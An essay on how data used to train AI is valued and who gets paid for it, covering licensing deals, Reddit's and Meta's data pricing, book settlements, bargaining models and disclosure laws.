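Suppose a forum spends $10 million on the staff and computers that collect and organise its posts. The accounts would record $10 million of investment in data. The users' writing may add nothing to that figure because the forum did not pay for it. If the forum started paying its writers $5 million, the recorded investment could rise to $15 million, although the posts would be the same.

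Statisticians have good reasons to use costs, because they can find them in a company's books and already value other things this way when there is no market price. A figure based on costs can be useful for tracking investment but, like a company's own accounts, it doesn't show how much users contributed. Valuing users' posts by what it would cost to replace them, as Kandpal and Raffel did for training data, would give a much higher figure.

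Ciuriak (2023) criticises methods based on costs or sales, and suggests inferring the value of data from the value of the companies that hold it. That would include what users contributed, but also the value of software, engineers and a lack of competition, which would then have to be separated from the value of the data.

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, try to measure how much data is worth to the companies that use it. Better data should help a company predict its revenue, so they use the accuracy of companies' forecasts to estimate how much data each company has. They put the total value of this data at about 1.5% of GDP, which would be $450 billion in an economy of $30 trillion. They also note that official figures leave out both the data people provide and the services they receive in exchange.

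The $450 billion estimate includes data that companies produced through their own work, and it is based on forecasting, so it doesn't measure what companies owe users. If a developer trains a chatbot on forum posts, the chatbot may get better at explaining dishwasher repairs without the developer getting better at predicting next year's revenue. The posts would then add little to the estimate.

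## What is paid for data today, and to whom

Developers already buy some data at prices they negotiate with the seller, usually without an exact measure of what the data adds to their models. The seller is often a company that did not produce the data.

### Seventy-three deals

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 data deals dated 2016 to 2025, drawn from news reports, company announcements and public filings. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of them.

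The list is incomplete, because many contracts are private, and it leans towards large American deals in English. It also includes entries that most people wouldn't call deals. Four are legal disputes, such as the one between The New York Times and OpenAI, and Jia and colleagues mark the status of six more as unclear.

For 57 of the 73 entries, no amount is public. Another 15 have public amounts that add up to $677.3 million, and the last has only a price per book. The entries break down like this:

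| Kind of data | Entries | Disclosed money |
|---|---|---|
| News | 26 | $292.0 million |
| Academic work and books | 15 | $119.0 million |
| Images | 16 | $106.0 million |
| Users' posts and other contributions | 14 | $87.5 million |
| Health records | 1 | $72.8 million |
| Audio | 1 | None |

News publishers receive 43% of the money, and most of their share comes from one contract between OpenAI and News Corp. Another 13% is paid for material from users, and all of that money goes to Reddit, Yelp and X.

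The total includes all five years of News Corp's $250 million contract but only one year of Reddit's $60 million-a-year contract with Google. Counting one year of both contracts would make the total $477.3 million, and counting five years of both would make it $917.3 million. Jia and colleagues also used the lowest figure when a report gave a range, so they counted four Shutterstock deals at $25 million each, though each could be worth up to twice that.

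Only six entries mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. They involve Adobe's stock photographers, voice actors at the speech company ElevenLabs, musicians at the music company Mubert, authors at the publisher HarperCollins, and news publishers that work with the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata. In the last two, the money goes to the publishers, and their journalists may not receive any of it.

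Of the six arrangements, only HarperCollins's has a public figure, $2,500 a book. Jia and colleagues compare this with the $677.3 million and conclude that creators' royalties "round to almost zero". That comparison is unfair because $2,500 is the price of a single book and $677.3 million is the total for whole archives. If writers had accepted the offer for 1,000 books, they would have received $2.5 million. The other five arrangements might pay a lot or very little.

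Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found a less extreme pattern in a smaller set of deals. Of 24 major ones, seven paid the original creators and 17 paid only intermediaries. They give HarperCollins's price as $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher, which explains the $2,500. They also report that journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde get 25% of the revenue from its deal. Jia and colleagues list Le Monde's deal with OpenAI without any revenue share, so their count of six is probably too low. On both lists, most deals pay the original creators nothing.

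### What Reddit earns from its users' posts

By early 2024, Reddit had signed data licences worth a total of $203 million over two to three years, according to the documents for its stock market listing. Jia and colleagues point out that Reddit passed none of this money on to the volunteers who wrote the posts. They also describe the full sum as already "banked", but most of it had yet to arrive.

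Reddit (2025) reported that its advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $549 million, up 74% from a year earlier. Its other revenue, which includes licensing, rose 7% to $36 million. A flat annual licensing fee doesn't go up when a developer uses the posts more. To get around this, Reddit asked Google and OpenAI in early talks for prices that could change over time and for help in getting their AI users to contribute to Reddit, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI*.

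In the second quarter of 2026, Reddit made $762 million of its $805 million in revenue from advertising, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*, and $43 million from all other sources. If Reddit had divided that $43 million among its 514.6 million weekly users, each would have received about 8 cents for the quarter, or 33 cents a year. Most of those users probably only read. If one in fifty wrote the posts and only they shared the money, each would have received about $17 a year.

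Reddit earns almost 18 times as much from advertising as from everything else, and advertisers pay because people come to read the posts. Someone who thinks Reddit owes its writers a share of its income should care more about the advertising than about the data licences. Reddit could answer that advertising pays for a forum the writers use for free. That answer is weaker for the licences, because Reddit ran the forum for years without them.

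Reddit has also sued Perplexity and three other companies over alleged scraping, according to Particle News' *Reddit tops Q3 forecasts, lifts outlook as AI ads power growth*. If Reddit wins, developers will find it harder to take the posts it sells without paying, but the users who wrote them will still have no claim to the money.

Reddit's relationship with Google has also become difficult. In July 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said of Google's AI summaries, in complaint, that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit." Bell (2026), in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, reported the remark amid rumours of a break between the two companies. EMARKETER adds that investors were worried about the dispute and falling traffic from Google to Reddit.

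At the second quarter's rate, Reddit makes about $3 billion a year from advertising. If AI summaries kept enough people away to reduce that by 2%, Reddit would lose about $61 million, slightly more than Google pays for the posts, so the licence could lose Reddit money overall.

### A discount for training data

Developers rarely put a price on their own customers' data, but Meta did so in August 2026. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) reported that Meta's new coding assistant, Muse Code, came with two prices. Programmers who connect their own software to Muse Spark, the model behind the assistant, have the same choice. According to Meta's documentation page *Models*, Meta does not train on the data of customers who pay the Standard price. Customers who choose the much cheaper Contributor price allow Meta to train future models on what they send and on the model's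 responses.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists the prices for the latest version. A million input tokens cost $1.25 at the Standard price and $0.10 at the Contributor price, and a million output tokens cost $4.25 or $0.20. A fairly large programming job might cost this much:

| | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million input tokens | $12.50 | $1.00 |
| 2 million output tokens | $8.50 | $0.40 |
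| Total | $21.00 | $1.40 |

Meta charges a customer $19.60 less if it can train on the customer's data. The venture capitalist Tunguz takes this discount as the value Meta puts on the data. For a job with 30 input tokens for every output token, the discount comes to $1.24 per million tokens. At that rate, a company that uses a billion tokens a day would pay about $454,000 more a year to keep its data out of training.

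This is an unusually clear price, and it doesn't look like a brief promotion. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, part of the documentation for a tool that connects to AI models, says the offer has no end date. The directory Enterprise DNA recorded no change in the previous version's Contributor price between 3 September and 25 November.

However, the $19.60 probably overstates what the data is worth to Meta. The cheaper service is more restricted, with LiteLLM listing a limit of 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 at the Standard price. The saving also shrinks when a program sends the same material repeatedly, as coding assistants often do. Meta charges only $0.15 per million tokens for repeated input at the Standard price and $0.002 at the Contributor price. If 9 million of the 10 million input tokens were repeats, the job would cost $11.10 at the Standard price and $0.52 at the Contributor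 price, a saving of $10.58.

Many Contributor customers would never have paid the full price. Meta presents the cheaper option as a way to build prototypes and run experiments. Suppose a student pays $1.40 for the job above but would not have run it at the Standard price of $21. The computing costs Meta $3, so it loses $1.60, which is in effect what it paid for the data. Meta gives up the full $19.60 discount only when the customer would otherwise have paid the Standard price.

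The saving also depends on the price of the alternatives. In November Meta introduced a cheaper model, Muse Ember, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for requests of ordinary length, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). The same job would cost $2 on Ember. If a customer finds Ember good enough and Meta does not use their data there, the Contributor price saves them only 60 cents compared with Ember.

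### Why an ordinary chat may fetch less

A coding session is unusually good training material because it often shows whether the model's work succeeded. The assistant changes a program, runs it, gets an error and tries again. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem may close the window without indicating whether the poem was good.

Mario Zechner, who develops an open coding tool called Pi, credits this kind of data with a large improvement in coding assistants between April and October 2025. He said in a comment relayed by InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026) that the improvement came from Anthropic's Claude Code, which saved its users' sessions by default and used them for training. This is one programmer's explanation, and better training methods could also account for much of the progress. But it would explain why Meta offers a discount of more than 90%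 for these sessions.

Business customers may also need a bigger discount than consumers. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the same article, thinks large companies choose more expensive plans to protect their data. A software company that shares a session might reveal how an unreleased product works. Someone who asks for a recipe has less to lose and might agree to share the conversation for a few cents.

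Even at Meta's rates, most people wouldn't earn much from their chats. Someone who sent 100,000 tokens to a chatbot in a month and got 100,000 back would save 52 cents. Tunguz's estimate of about $12 a month is for a person who uses 10 million tokens. That is several million words, far more than anyone could type or read in a month, though a coding assistant can easily use that many.

Most users aren't offered even the 52 cents. A ChatGPT subscriber who turns off training pays the same as one who leaves it on. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* describes how Meta trains generative AI on people's public posts and comments without giving them a discount. The programmer gets one because Meta has to persuade her to choose the discounted price over the Standard price, whereas it doesn't have to persuade people who have already posted publicly on Facebook.

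### Selling recordings

Some people sell their data directly, mostly recordings and other finished work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give prices of €0.30 to €2 for a track by an independent musician and $1 to $4 for a minute of video. At those prices, a 12-track album would earn €3.60 to €24, and an hour of footage $60 to $240. Most data licences are non-exclusive, so the seller may be able to license the same recording again. A filmmaker with 200 hours of unused footage could make $12,000 to $48,000 from one licence, but few musicians could live on what their tracks would earn.

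Selling more personal data is difficult because buyers can't easily check what they are getting. Suppose a woman offers to sell recordings of 100 phone calls with her mother. The buyer wants to know whether the sound is clear, whether the calls are real and whether the mother agreed. If the buyer listens to everything first, it can keep a copy and refuse to pay. If it can't listen, it will offer less because the recordings might be useless. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox, and add that even listening to every call wouldn't show whether the sale is legal.

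A marketplace can help by checking the recordings itself, but it charges a fee, and the seller has to trust it with the recordings. Jia and colleagues find that existing data marketplaces usually show buyers only a small sample and a short description. Most also charge a fixed price or a subscription, which has little to do with how useful the data turns out to be.

Companies that sell lists of people with particular illnesses have fewer of these problems. They can build a reputation with regular buyers and sell thousands of names at once. Even if the people on the list received the full eight cents a name mentioned earlier, they would not earn much.

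### People who work to order

Developers pay far more for data made to order than for existing data. Mercor, which finds specialists to write training material, takes in about $450 million a year, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That is two-thirds of the total disclosed in Jia and colleagues' list, which covers ten years. Mercor keeps part of its revenue, because it adds its own charge to the specialists' hourly pay.

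Tunguz puts the price of specialists at $25 to more than $100 an hour, without giving a source. At $50 an hour, ten hours of work a week would cost the developer $500, though the worker would get less after the platform's fee. Tunguz also estimates that a specialist's checked, step-by-step solution costs between $5 and $50. Meta's discount comes to about a third of a cent for a 3,000-token exchange, less than a thousandth of the cost of even the cheapest specialist solution.

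Quality explains part of the difference in pay. For paid work, the developer chooses the problem and somebody checks the answer, whereas a user's session may contain nothing new. Timing also matters, because a chemist who thinks the pay is too low can decline to write a solution, but someone who has already posted one on a forum no longer has that choice.

### Authors in the Bartz settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case in which the memo about paying data producers came to light, settled for $1.5 billion. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, before legal costs. If those costs took a fifth and the author split the rest equally with a publisher, the author would receive about $1,200.

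That is close to the $2,500 that HarperCollins authors get for licensing a book, but HarperCollins sells permission to train on the book, whereas Anthropic settled a claim about piracy, not training. When Anthropic bought a printed book and scanned it, the author was owed only the usual royalty on one sale.

The settlement also covered only books whose copyright had been registered in the United States in time. If three novels helped Claude equally, but Anthropic downloaded a registered one and an unregistered one from a pirate library and bought the third in a shop, only the first would qualify for the $3,000.

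### What it would cost to write everything again

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text, and their figures are much larger than any of these payments. They found that even at low wages, the writing would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model.

Suppose a model is trained on 10 trillion words, and people write 1,000 words an hour for $10 an hour. Writing that much text would take them 10 billion hours and cost $100 billion.

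But replacing a text can cost far more than the text is worth. At one cent a word, a 200,000-word diary about the weather would cost $2,000 to write again, yet losing it might make no noticeable difference to a developer. The same applies to a whole collection of text. Suppose the most useful trillion words would add $30 billion to a developer's income and the other nine trillion would add $20 billion. The developer would pay $10 billion for the first trillion but refuse to pay $90 billion for the rest. The whole collection is worth $50 billion to the developer, half the $100 billion it would cost to replace.

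Replacing data can also cost far less than the data is worth. The corrections to legal answers brought in $50 million, but lawyers could replace them for $10 million. A sensible buyer will therefore pay no more than the replacement cost, provided someone can supply the replacement, and may pay less.

The same novel can have very different prices. A publisher might pay $50,000 to commission a similar one. A licence at HarperCollins's rate would bring in $5,000, and a settlement like the one in Bartz would bring in $3,000. Removing the novel from the training data might cost the developer nothing.

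### Who is able to refuse

Money goes mostly to those who can stop a developer from using the data or make it expensive to use without permission. How much the data helps the model matters less. The best example is Wikipedia, which appeared in Google's results more often than any other website in the 2018 audit but isn't in Jia and colleagues' list, because its licence lets anyone copy the articles. The foundation that runs it sells some companies a faster and more convenient feed, but can't charge for the articles themselves. News publishers, who can threaten to sue over copyright, have the most entries on the list.

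Payment also depends more on holding the rights than on doing the work. Academic publishers usually control the rights to the articles and books they publish. Jia and colleagues collected reports that Taylor & Francis made a $10 million deal with Microsoft without its authors' knowledge, and that Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors to ask whether they wanted to take part in AI licensing. Whether authors were asked depended on their publisher, not on how useful their work was to a model. The health company Tempus has licensed data for $72.8 million, and Jia and colleagues record no share for the patients.

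There are some good reasons to pay whoever holds the rights. Publishers select, edit and store what they sell, and a developer can sign one contract with News Corp more easily than thousands with its journalists. Wikipedia's editors chose to give their work away, and many would be unhappy if the site began charging readers or refusing copies. But patients generate data because they need treatment, not in order to supply a dataset, and most people who joined Reddit before 2020 had no reason to think about AI licences when they accepted its terms.

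Owning the rights to a post isn't enough to get paid for it. Reddit's terms leave the copyright with the writer and give Reddit permission to use and license the post. Someone who explained a dishwasher repair on Reddit could therefore offer Google a licence of her own, but Google would have little reason to buy it, since it already has her post from Reddit and others that explain the same repair.

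## Whether ignorance keeps the price low and disclosure would raise it

Someone who explained a dishwasher repair on Reddit probably doesn't know how much Reddit earns from its archive, let alone how much her post adds to those earnings. Some researchers think this ignorance is a large part of why she gets nothing.

A company with few rivals can underpay anyone, but Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues thought the siren servers had gone further than an ordinary dominant employer. Workers in a one-factory town may earn very little, but they know that they are working and that the factory needs them, whereas users who see their searches as consumption don't think to ask for a wage.

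Vincent and colleagues made a similar argument in their audit of Google's results. They wrote that developers know many of their systems would struggle without a constant supply of data labour, while most people have "very little understanding of the value" of what they supply. The proposed remedy was for researchers to measure what people's data is worth to intelligent systems and make them aware of it. Vincent and colleagues traced this idea to a 2017 conference panel that included Brent Hecht, a co-author of the audit. In his slides for that panel, *The 2016 U.S. Election and HCI*, Hecht (2017) blamed computing for part of the growth in income inequality, so he wanted more than a fairer price for search data.

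The argument rests on four claims: developers know what data is worth, users do not, users' ignorance lowers the price, and disclosure would raise it. The first two could be true even if something other than users' ignorance determined the price.

### What developers know

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues expected data to be easier to value in AI than in most industries, because companies keep records of how their systems performed at different times and with different data. They were working on a valuation method at Microsoft. Anthropic has a financial model for valuing text from different sources, and Meta has put a price on its customers' coding sessions.

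This applies to data in bulk, because developers can't reliably tell how much a single post, such as one about a dishwasher, contributed. A developer therefore knows much more than Reddit's users about the combined value of Reddit's posts, but hardly more than the writer of a single post about what that post is worth. The ignorance argument, if it holds, should be strongest for large collections.

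### What users know

People know little about what their data earns. Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022), in *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, asked 250 people to estimate how much Facebook earned from each user and how much it had paid each affected person in a privacy settlement. 53 people said they didn't know what Facebook earned, and 79 said they didn't know what it had paid. Many of those who guessed Facebook's earnings guessed too low.

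A Spanish research group tried to fix this with a browser extension called the Data Valuation Tool for Facebook Users, or FDVT, which it released in October 2016. While someone scrolls through Facebook, the extension counts the advertisements and clicks and shows a running estimate of the money they bring in. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018) explains the calculation:

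estimated revenue = ads shown × price per ad + clicks × price per click

The price per ad depends on the user's profile. If advertisers pay half a cent to show an ad to someone like her and 50 cents for a click, a session with 40 ads and one click costs them 70 cents.

*FDVT* (2017), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that people were deeply unaware of what their information was worth, that the extension reduced this gap, and that a third of those who tested it used it substantially. None of these main findings concerns whether people spent less time on Facebook, changed their settings or asked for money. The extension also reached few people. A doctoral thesis on the project, *Design, analysis and implementation of advanced methodologies to measure the socio-economic impact* (2021), reports more than 10,000 installations and coverage in over 100 media outlets. Facebook had 2.8 billion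 monthly users at the time, so about one in 280,000 had installed it. Those who did were presumably more curious about the subject than most.

The 70 cents reflects her attention as much as her data. Facebook could still show her 40 ads if it knew nothing about her, although advertisers would probably pay less for them.

### A buyer who can test what it buys

*Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) argues that the buyer has the advantage in the market for training data. A developer can train small models on a dataset to see how useful it is, while the owner lacks the computers for such tests and has only a rough idea. In other markets where quality is hard to see, the seller usually has the advantage, as when the owner of a used car knows whether it breaks down and the buyer has to guess.

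Suppose eight small publishers each own an archive. Four archives are good, and each is worth $100,000 to a developer. The other four are poor and worth $20,000 each. Preparing and sending an archive costs its owner $10,000. The developer tests all eight and knows which are good. Each publisher has only a hint of its own archive's quality, such as how often other websites link to its articles, and the hint is right three times out of four.

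A publisher with an encouraging hint therefore has a 75% chance of owning a good archive and expects it to be worth

0.75 × $100,000 + 0.25 × $20,000 = $80,000

The same calculation for a publisher with a discouraging hint gives $40,000. If each publisher asks for what it expects its archive to be worth, the developer faces these prices:

| Number of archives | True value | Hint | Price | Developer's gain on each |
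|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100,000 | Encouraging | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | Discouraging | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | Encouraging | $80,000 | None, because it doesn't buy |
| 3 | $20,000 | Discouraging | $40,000 | None, because it doesn't buy |

The developer buys the four good archives, which are worth $400,000 to it, for $280,000. Its best bargain is the good archive whose owner thought it was poor. The owners of the poor archives ask too much and sell nothing, although they could have made a profit at $20,000. If every publisher had known the quality of its archive and charged what it was worth to the developer, the developer would have gained nothing.

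So far ignorance has lowered the price, which fits the argument, but the publishers in this example can name their own prices. He and colleagues also consider a developer that makes a single owner a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It offers $10,000, just enough to cover the owner's costs, whether the archive is good or poor. The owner accepts because the alternative is nothing, so neither a better hint nor complete knowledge would get the owner more money.

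In between, He and colleagues let the price depend on the seller's bargaining power, θ, which runs from 0 to 1:

price = θ × the value the seller expects + (1 − θ) × the seller's cost

For the publisher who owns a good archive but has a discouraging hint, the formula gives these prices:

| Bargaining power (θ) | Price if the publisher relies on the hint | Price if it knows the archive is good |
|---|---|---|
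| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | $13,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.5 | $25,000 | $55,000 |
| 1 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

Knowledge is worth $60,000 to a publisher with full bargaining power, $6,000 to one with a tenth of that power, and nothing to one with none.

The developer also keeps its advantage in an extension of the model where it picks an owner and the two then negotiate. Even if the owner gets all of the expected gain, it can't ask for a share of value it doesn't know about, so the developer in the example still gains $60,000 on the underrated archive. He and colleagues show that this holds in general as long as the owner remains unsure. It also holds when testing costs money, provided that a test costs less than the developer expects to gain from it.

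A larger market is worse for sellers. With 80 publishers instead of eight, the developer could expect to find ten underrated archives. Slightly improving the sellers' information might even help a developer that needs only one archive. If the hints were right nine times out of ten, fewer owners of good archives would have discouraging hints, but those who did would trust them more and charge $28,000 instead of $40,000. In a large enough market, the developer would still find one of them.

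Underestimating an archive costs its owner more when the buyer is building a leading model. In the model, a developer that wants its system to solve a fraction z of all tasks, using data of quality b, needs this much computing:

computing = (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1

To solve half of all tasks, a developer needs 1 unit of computing with data of quality 1 and about 0.4 with data of quality 2. To solve 99% of them, it needs 99 units with the worse data and only 9 with the better. Better data saves about 0.6 units in the first case and 90 in the second. These numbers come from a simplified formula chosen to resemble real scaling laws, and their exact values aren't estimates for any real developer.

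The publishers in the example also ask for too little. A publisher that knows the developer tests everything can ask for $100,000 without knowing whether its archive is good. After a discouraging hint, it has a one-in-four chance of selling and making $90,000, which averages $22,500. If it asks for $40,000, it still sells only when the archive is good, and averages just $7,500. In a fuller version of the model, He and colleagues let sellers choose prices with this in mind and allow for many levels of quality. The developer still gains whenever an archive turns out better than its price reflects, but a seller who understands its own ignorance does better than one who doesn't.

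He and colleagues recommend measures such as certification and independent testing, so that owners would learn what the developer already knows. This could help a local newspaper or a medium-sized forum. But the sellers in the model own whole datasets, and someone accepting a search engine's terms is much closer to the top row of the table.

### Telling people what Facebook earns

Experiments on ordinary users have mostly measured how much they ask for their data, not how much anyone pays them. In the best one, by Collis and colleagues, 4,149 Facebook users named the smallest sum they would accept for their entire Facebook archive, including photographs and private messages. The study took place in summer 2021, and its participants were chosen to resemble the American internet population.

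The researchers would later draw a price at random. People whose minimum was below that price could upload their archive and receive the full price. Someone willing to accept $200 therefore had no reason to say $500, because she would miss the sale if the price was $300. The offers were real, and 14 of the 18 people who qualified uploaded their data.

Before the draw, each participant read one of two randomly assigned messages. One said that Facebook was expected to earn about $400 from each North American user over the next three years. The other said that Facebook had paid $400 to each person affected in a 2020 privacy settlement. Participants could then change their minimum.

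Before reading the messages, participants asked for a median minimum of $750, and about a quarter wanted $10,000 or more. Afterwards, 28.6% changed their answer. Among those who had asked for less than $400, 53% did, and nearly all of them raised it. People who had asked for more hardly changed their answers. Another 251 people were invited to reconsider without being told anything, and only 2.3% changed their answer, so the messages made a difference.

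Among people who had started below $400, slightly more changed their minds after reading the settlement message (55%) than after reading the revenue message (49%). Their written explanations suggest why. Those who had read about revenue were more likely to mention what their data was worth to companies, while those who had read about the settlement were more likely to say that it was too sensitive to part with.

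The information also narrowed some of the differences between groups. Before participants received it, the median minimum was $558 for women and $1,000 for men, and $500 for Black participants and $1,000 for white ones. Women and Black participants were both about 5 percentage points more likely than others to revise their answers, but part of each gap remained. Earlier research that Collis and colleagues cite found that advertisers often pay more to reach women than men, so women's lower minimums did not reflect a lower market value.

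These results support the claim that some people ask for too little because they lack information. But 60.9% of participants had asked for at least $400 before reading anything. That is at least as much as Facebook expected to earn from them in three years. Many people who don't know what their data earns guess high or don't want to sell.

It is harder to say what the higher demands would do to the price. Collis and colleagues think that better-informed people could negotiate for more. Their published percentages show how many people would have accepted an offer on either side of $400:

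| Offer for the archive | Would accept before the message | Would accept after it |
|---|---|---|
| Just under $400 | 39.1% | 29.9% |
| Just over $400 | 40.0% | 37.2% |

A company offering $399 would have lost almost a quarter of its willing sellers and might have had to pay more. It could have regained most of them by offering $2 more, because many people who raised their minimum raised it to exactly $400. The share who named that amount rose from 0.9% to 7.3%.

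Whether the company would raise its offer depends on how badly it needs the archives. If it could manage with three-quarters as many, it might leave the offer at $399, and the people who had raised their minimum would get nothing. Someone who had underestimated the risk of sharing her messages would be better off for not selling. But someone who would have sold for $200, and refused $399 only because she had heard what Facebook earned, would be $199 worse off than if she had accepted.

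Collis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 652 members of the Data Dividend Project, a campaign to make technology companies pay for data. Their median minimum was higher, at $1,000, but those who had asked for less than $400 were just as open to persuasion, and 58.7% of them raised their minimum. Even people who had joined the campaign had no settled idea of what their data was worth. Like everyone else on Facebook, they were also still supplying it for no cash.

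### The DASHBOARD bill

Quartz's *How can you measure the worth of your data* reports that the American senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the DASHBOARD Act on 24 June 2019. At least every 90 days, services with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States would have had to tell each user what data they collected and give an assessment of its value. They would also have had to report the total value of their users' data each year to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors.

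The bill left it to the commission to develop methods for calculating these values, which could have differed between types of business. The bill never got out of committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021.

The choice of method would have mattered a great deal. Suppose a social network earns $30 a year from the average user. Without any personal data, it could still earn $20 per user from untargeted advertising, so the data adds $10. If only one user withheld her data, the network would lose $4, because it could infer most of what it wanted to know about her from other people's data. It could truthfully report that her data is worth $30, $10 or $4. It would probably prefer to give users the $4 figure, though it might prefer a larger total for investors.

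California has a narrower rule for businesses that offer customers discounts or other benefits in exchange for their data. Collis and colleagues based their revenue message on the draft rule, which called for a good-faith estimate of what a consumer's data is worth to the business. The final rule lets a business choose among several ways to calculate that worth, including the marginal or average value of a consumer's data. For the social network above, the marginal and average values could differ by a factor of two or more.

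### Laws that disclose sources

More recent laws require developers to disclose where their training data came from, but not what it is worth. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary has to cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information.

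The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data for general-purpose models. The official template asks developers to list the web domains they scraped the most text from, and to say whether they trained on people's interactions with their products. Neither law requires developers to report how much any source improved their models or what they paid for it.

A summary like this is most useful to organisations that can act on it. If a newspaper finds its website on the list, it can ask for a licence or consult a lawyer. The person who wrote the dishwasher post might find reddit.com on the same list, but she would not learn whether the developer used her post, and she would have no right to payment if it did. A chatbot user who reads that the company trains on conversations can at least turn off training in the settings.

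Companies have disclosed little beyond what the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on what they reveal. The average score was about 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. Training data was among the subjects developers revealed least about.

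Lawmakers could also require developers to publish the prices in their licensing contracts. This would avoid the difficulty of estimating value, since the parties have already agreed on a number. Most of the deals in Jia and colleagues' list have no public amount. A small publisher negotiating its first licence would have a better guide to what to charge if it could see what similar archives had sold for. But published prices could also help buyers, since a developer could more easily check that it was paying no more than its rivals.

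### Knowing the price and having nowhere to go

The main rival explanation for low pay is that users lack alternatives, even if they know what their data is worth. If all users learned exactly what their chats were worth to OpenAI, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber whose chats earned the company $5 a month would have a reason to turn off training, but she would still have no way to get paid.

Competition can make up for a seller's ignorance. Suppose she learned nothing, but three equally good chatbots competed for her chats by offering discounts. She could choose the largest discount without knowing what her chats earned. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about art can get a good price for a painting at auction if at least two bidders understand its value. Knowledge does little for a seller who can't refuse or go elsewhere.

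Bidding does less to raise the price of data that several developers can use. If two developers want a newspaper's archive, each can buy a licence, so neither has to outbid the other unless the newspaper offers only one. The model by He and colleagues has a single developer, and adding others would not necessarily stop an owner who underestimated its archive's value from accepting too little.

A lack of alternatives seems to explain what people earn from their data today better than ignorance does. Reddit has published the value of its data licences but still pays its users nothing for their posts. The programmers who share their sessions with Meta have both information and a choice, but Meta pays them because they have a choice.

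Fully informed people can also accept a low price, as Ana and Ben did, if other people's data already reveals most of what theirs would.

Ignorance may still partly explain why alternatives are scarce. People are unlikely to switch services, join a campaign or vote for a new law to protect something they think is worthless. But public criticism led Google to give users a better choice over their search history in November, and that criticism did not depend on anyone knowing what a search was worth.

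Vincent and colleagues similarly suggested that making Wikipedia's value visible might encourage search companies to credit it more prominently, or to donate money or data. This would rely on companies' concern for their reputation rather than on bargaining. It might suit volunteers who want recognition more than payment, but a company can stop donating whenever it loses interest.

### The risk of publishing a small number

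Disclosure could also weaken users' case if the figure is lower than they expect. The Polish Economic Institute's *How much is our data worth?* estimated that in 2020 Google earned 10.16 złoty (roughly $2.60) a month from each Polish user's data and Facebook earned 8.52 złoty (roughly $2.20). These figures cover all the advertising revenue that the institute attributed to Polish users, so even a generous share would be less than the price of a coffee a month. Facebook's worldwide average was not much higher. Its advertising revenue of $84 billion that year came to about $30 for each of its 2.8 billion users, or $2.50 a month, compared with about $133 a year in the message that Collis and colleagues showed to Americans.

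Someone who had never thought about her data might want more for it after hearing that it earns $26 a year, but someone who had imagined it earned thousands might lose interest. A company could quote the figure whenever a politician proposed paying users for their data. A small number could also make it seem that little is at stake for users' privacy.

The experiment gives some reassurance on this, because people who had asked for more than $400 did not lower their demands when they read that figure. Other sums had similar effects in a pilot study. But these participants were deciding whether to hand over their private messages, and they may have had reasons to refuse that no figure would change. People may react differently to a low estimate for data they care less about, such as their searches for train times. The cluster of answers at exactly $400 also suggests that a published figure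 can become the sum people think they should ask for. A figure of $26 could hardly have raised anyone's demands, because very few people would have asked for less than that.

Disclosing the total paid for users' data may be more useful than disclosing a figure for each person. The $60 million a year that Google pays for Reddit's archive comes to about 12 cents for each of Reddit's weekly users. That is too little for one person to argue over, but the total is large enough to justify hiring lawyers.

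## Whether collective bargaining would give users more

The most obvious threat that lawyers bargaining for Reddit's writers could make is that the writers will stop posting. If one writer stops, a developer loses almost nothing, because other people have usually explained the same thing. The developer loses an explanation only if everyone who could have supplied it refuses to post.

Suppose m people know how to do a particular repair, and a share s of all writers refuse to post, at random. The chance that all m of them refuse is

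share of such repairs lost = s^m

| People who know the repair | 1% refuse | 30% refuse | 90% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | Almost none | Almost none | 35% |

The developer hardly notices when 1% of users refuse to share their data, but it loses more than a third of even the best-known repairs when 90% refuse. Much smaller groups can do damage if their members have rare knowledge.

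Organising a refusal is difficult because each person would prefer the others to do it. Anyone who joins gives up something, such as good recommendations, but barely affects the outcome, and would probably benefit from a better deal even without joining. In MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), the researcher Ali Alkhatib says that someone who uses a search engine for five seconds may not see themselves as part of a community.

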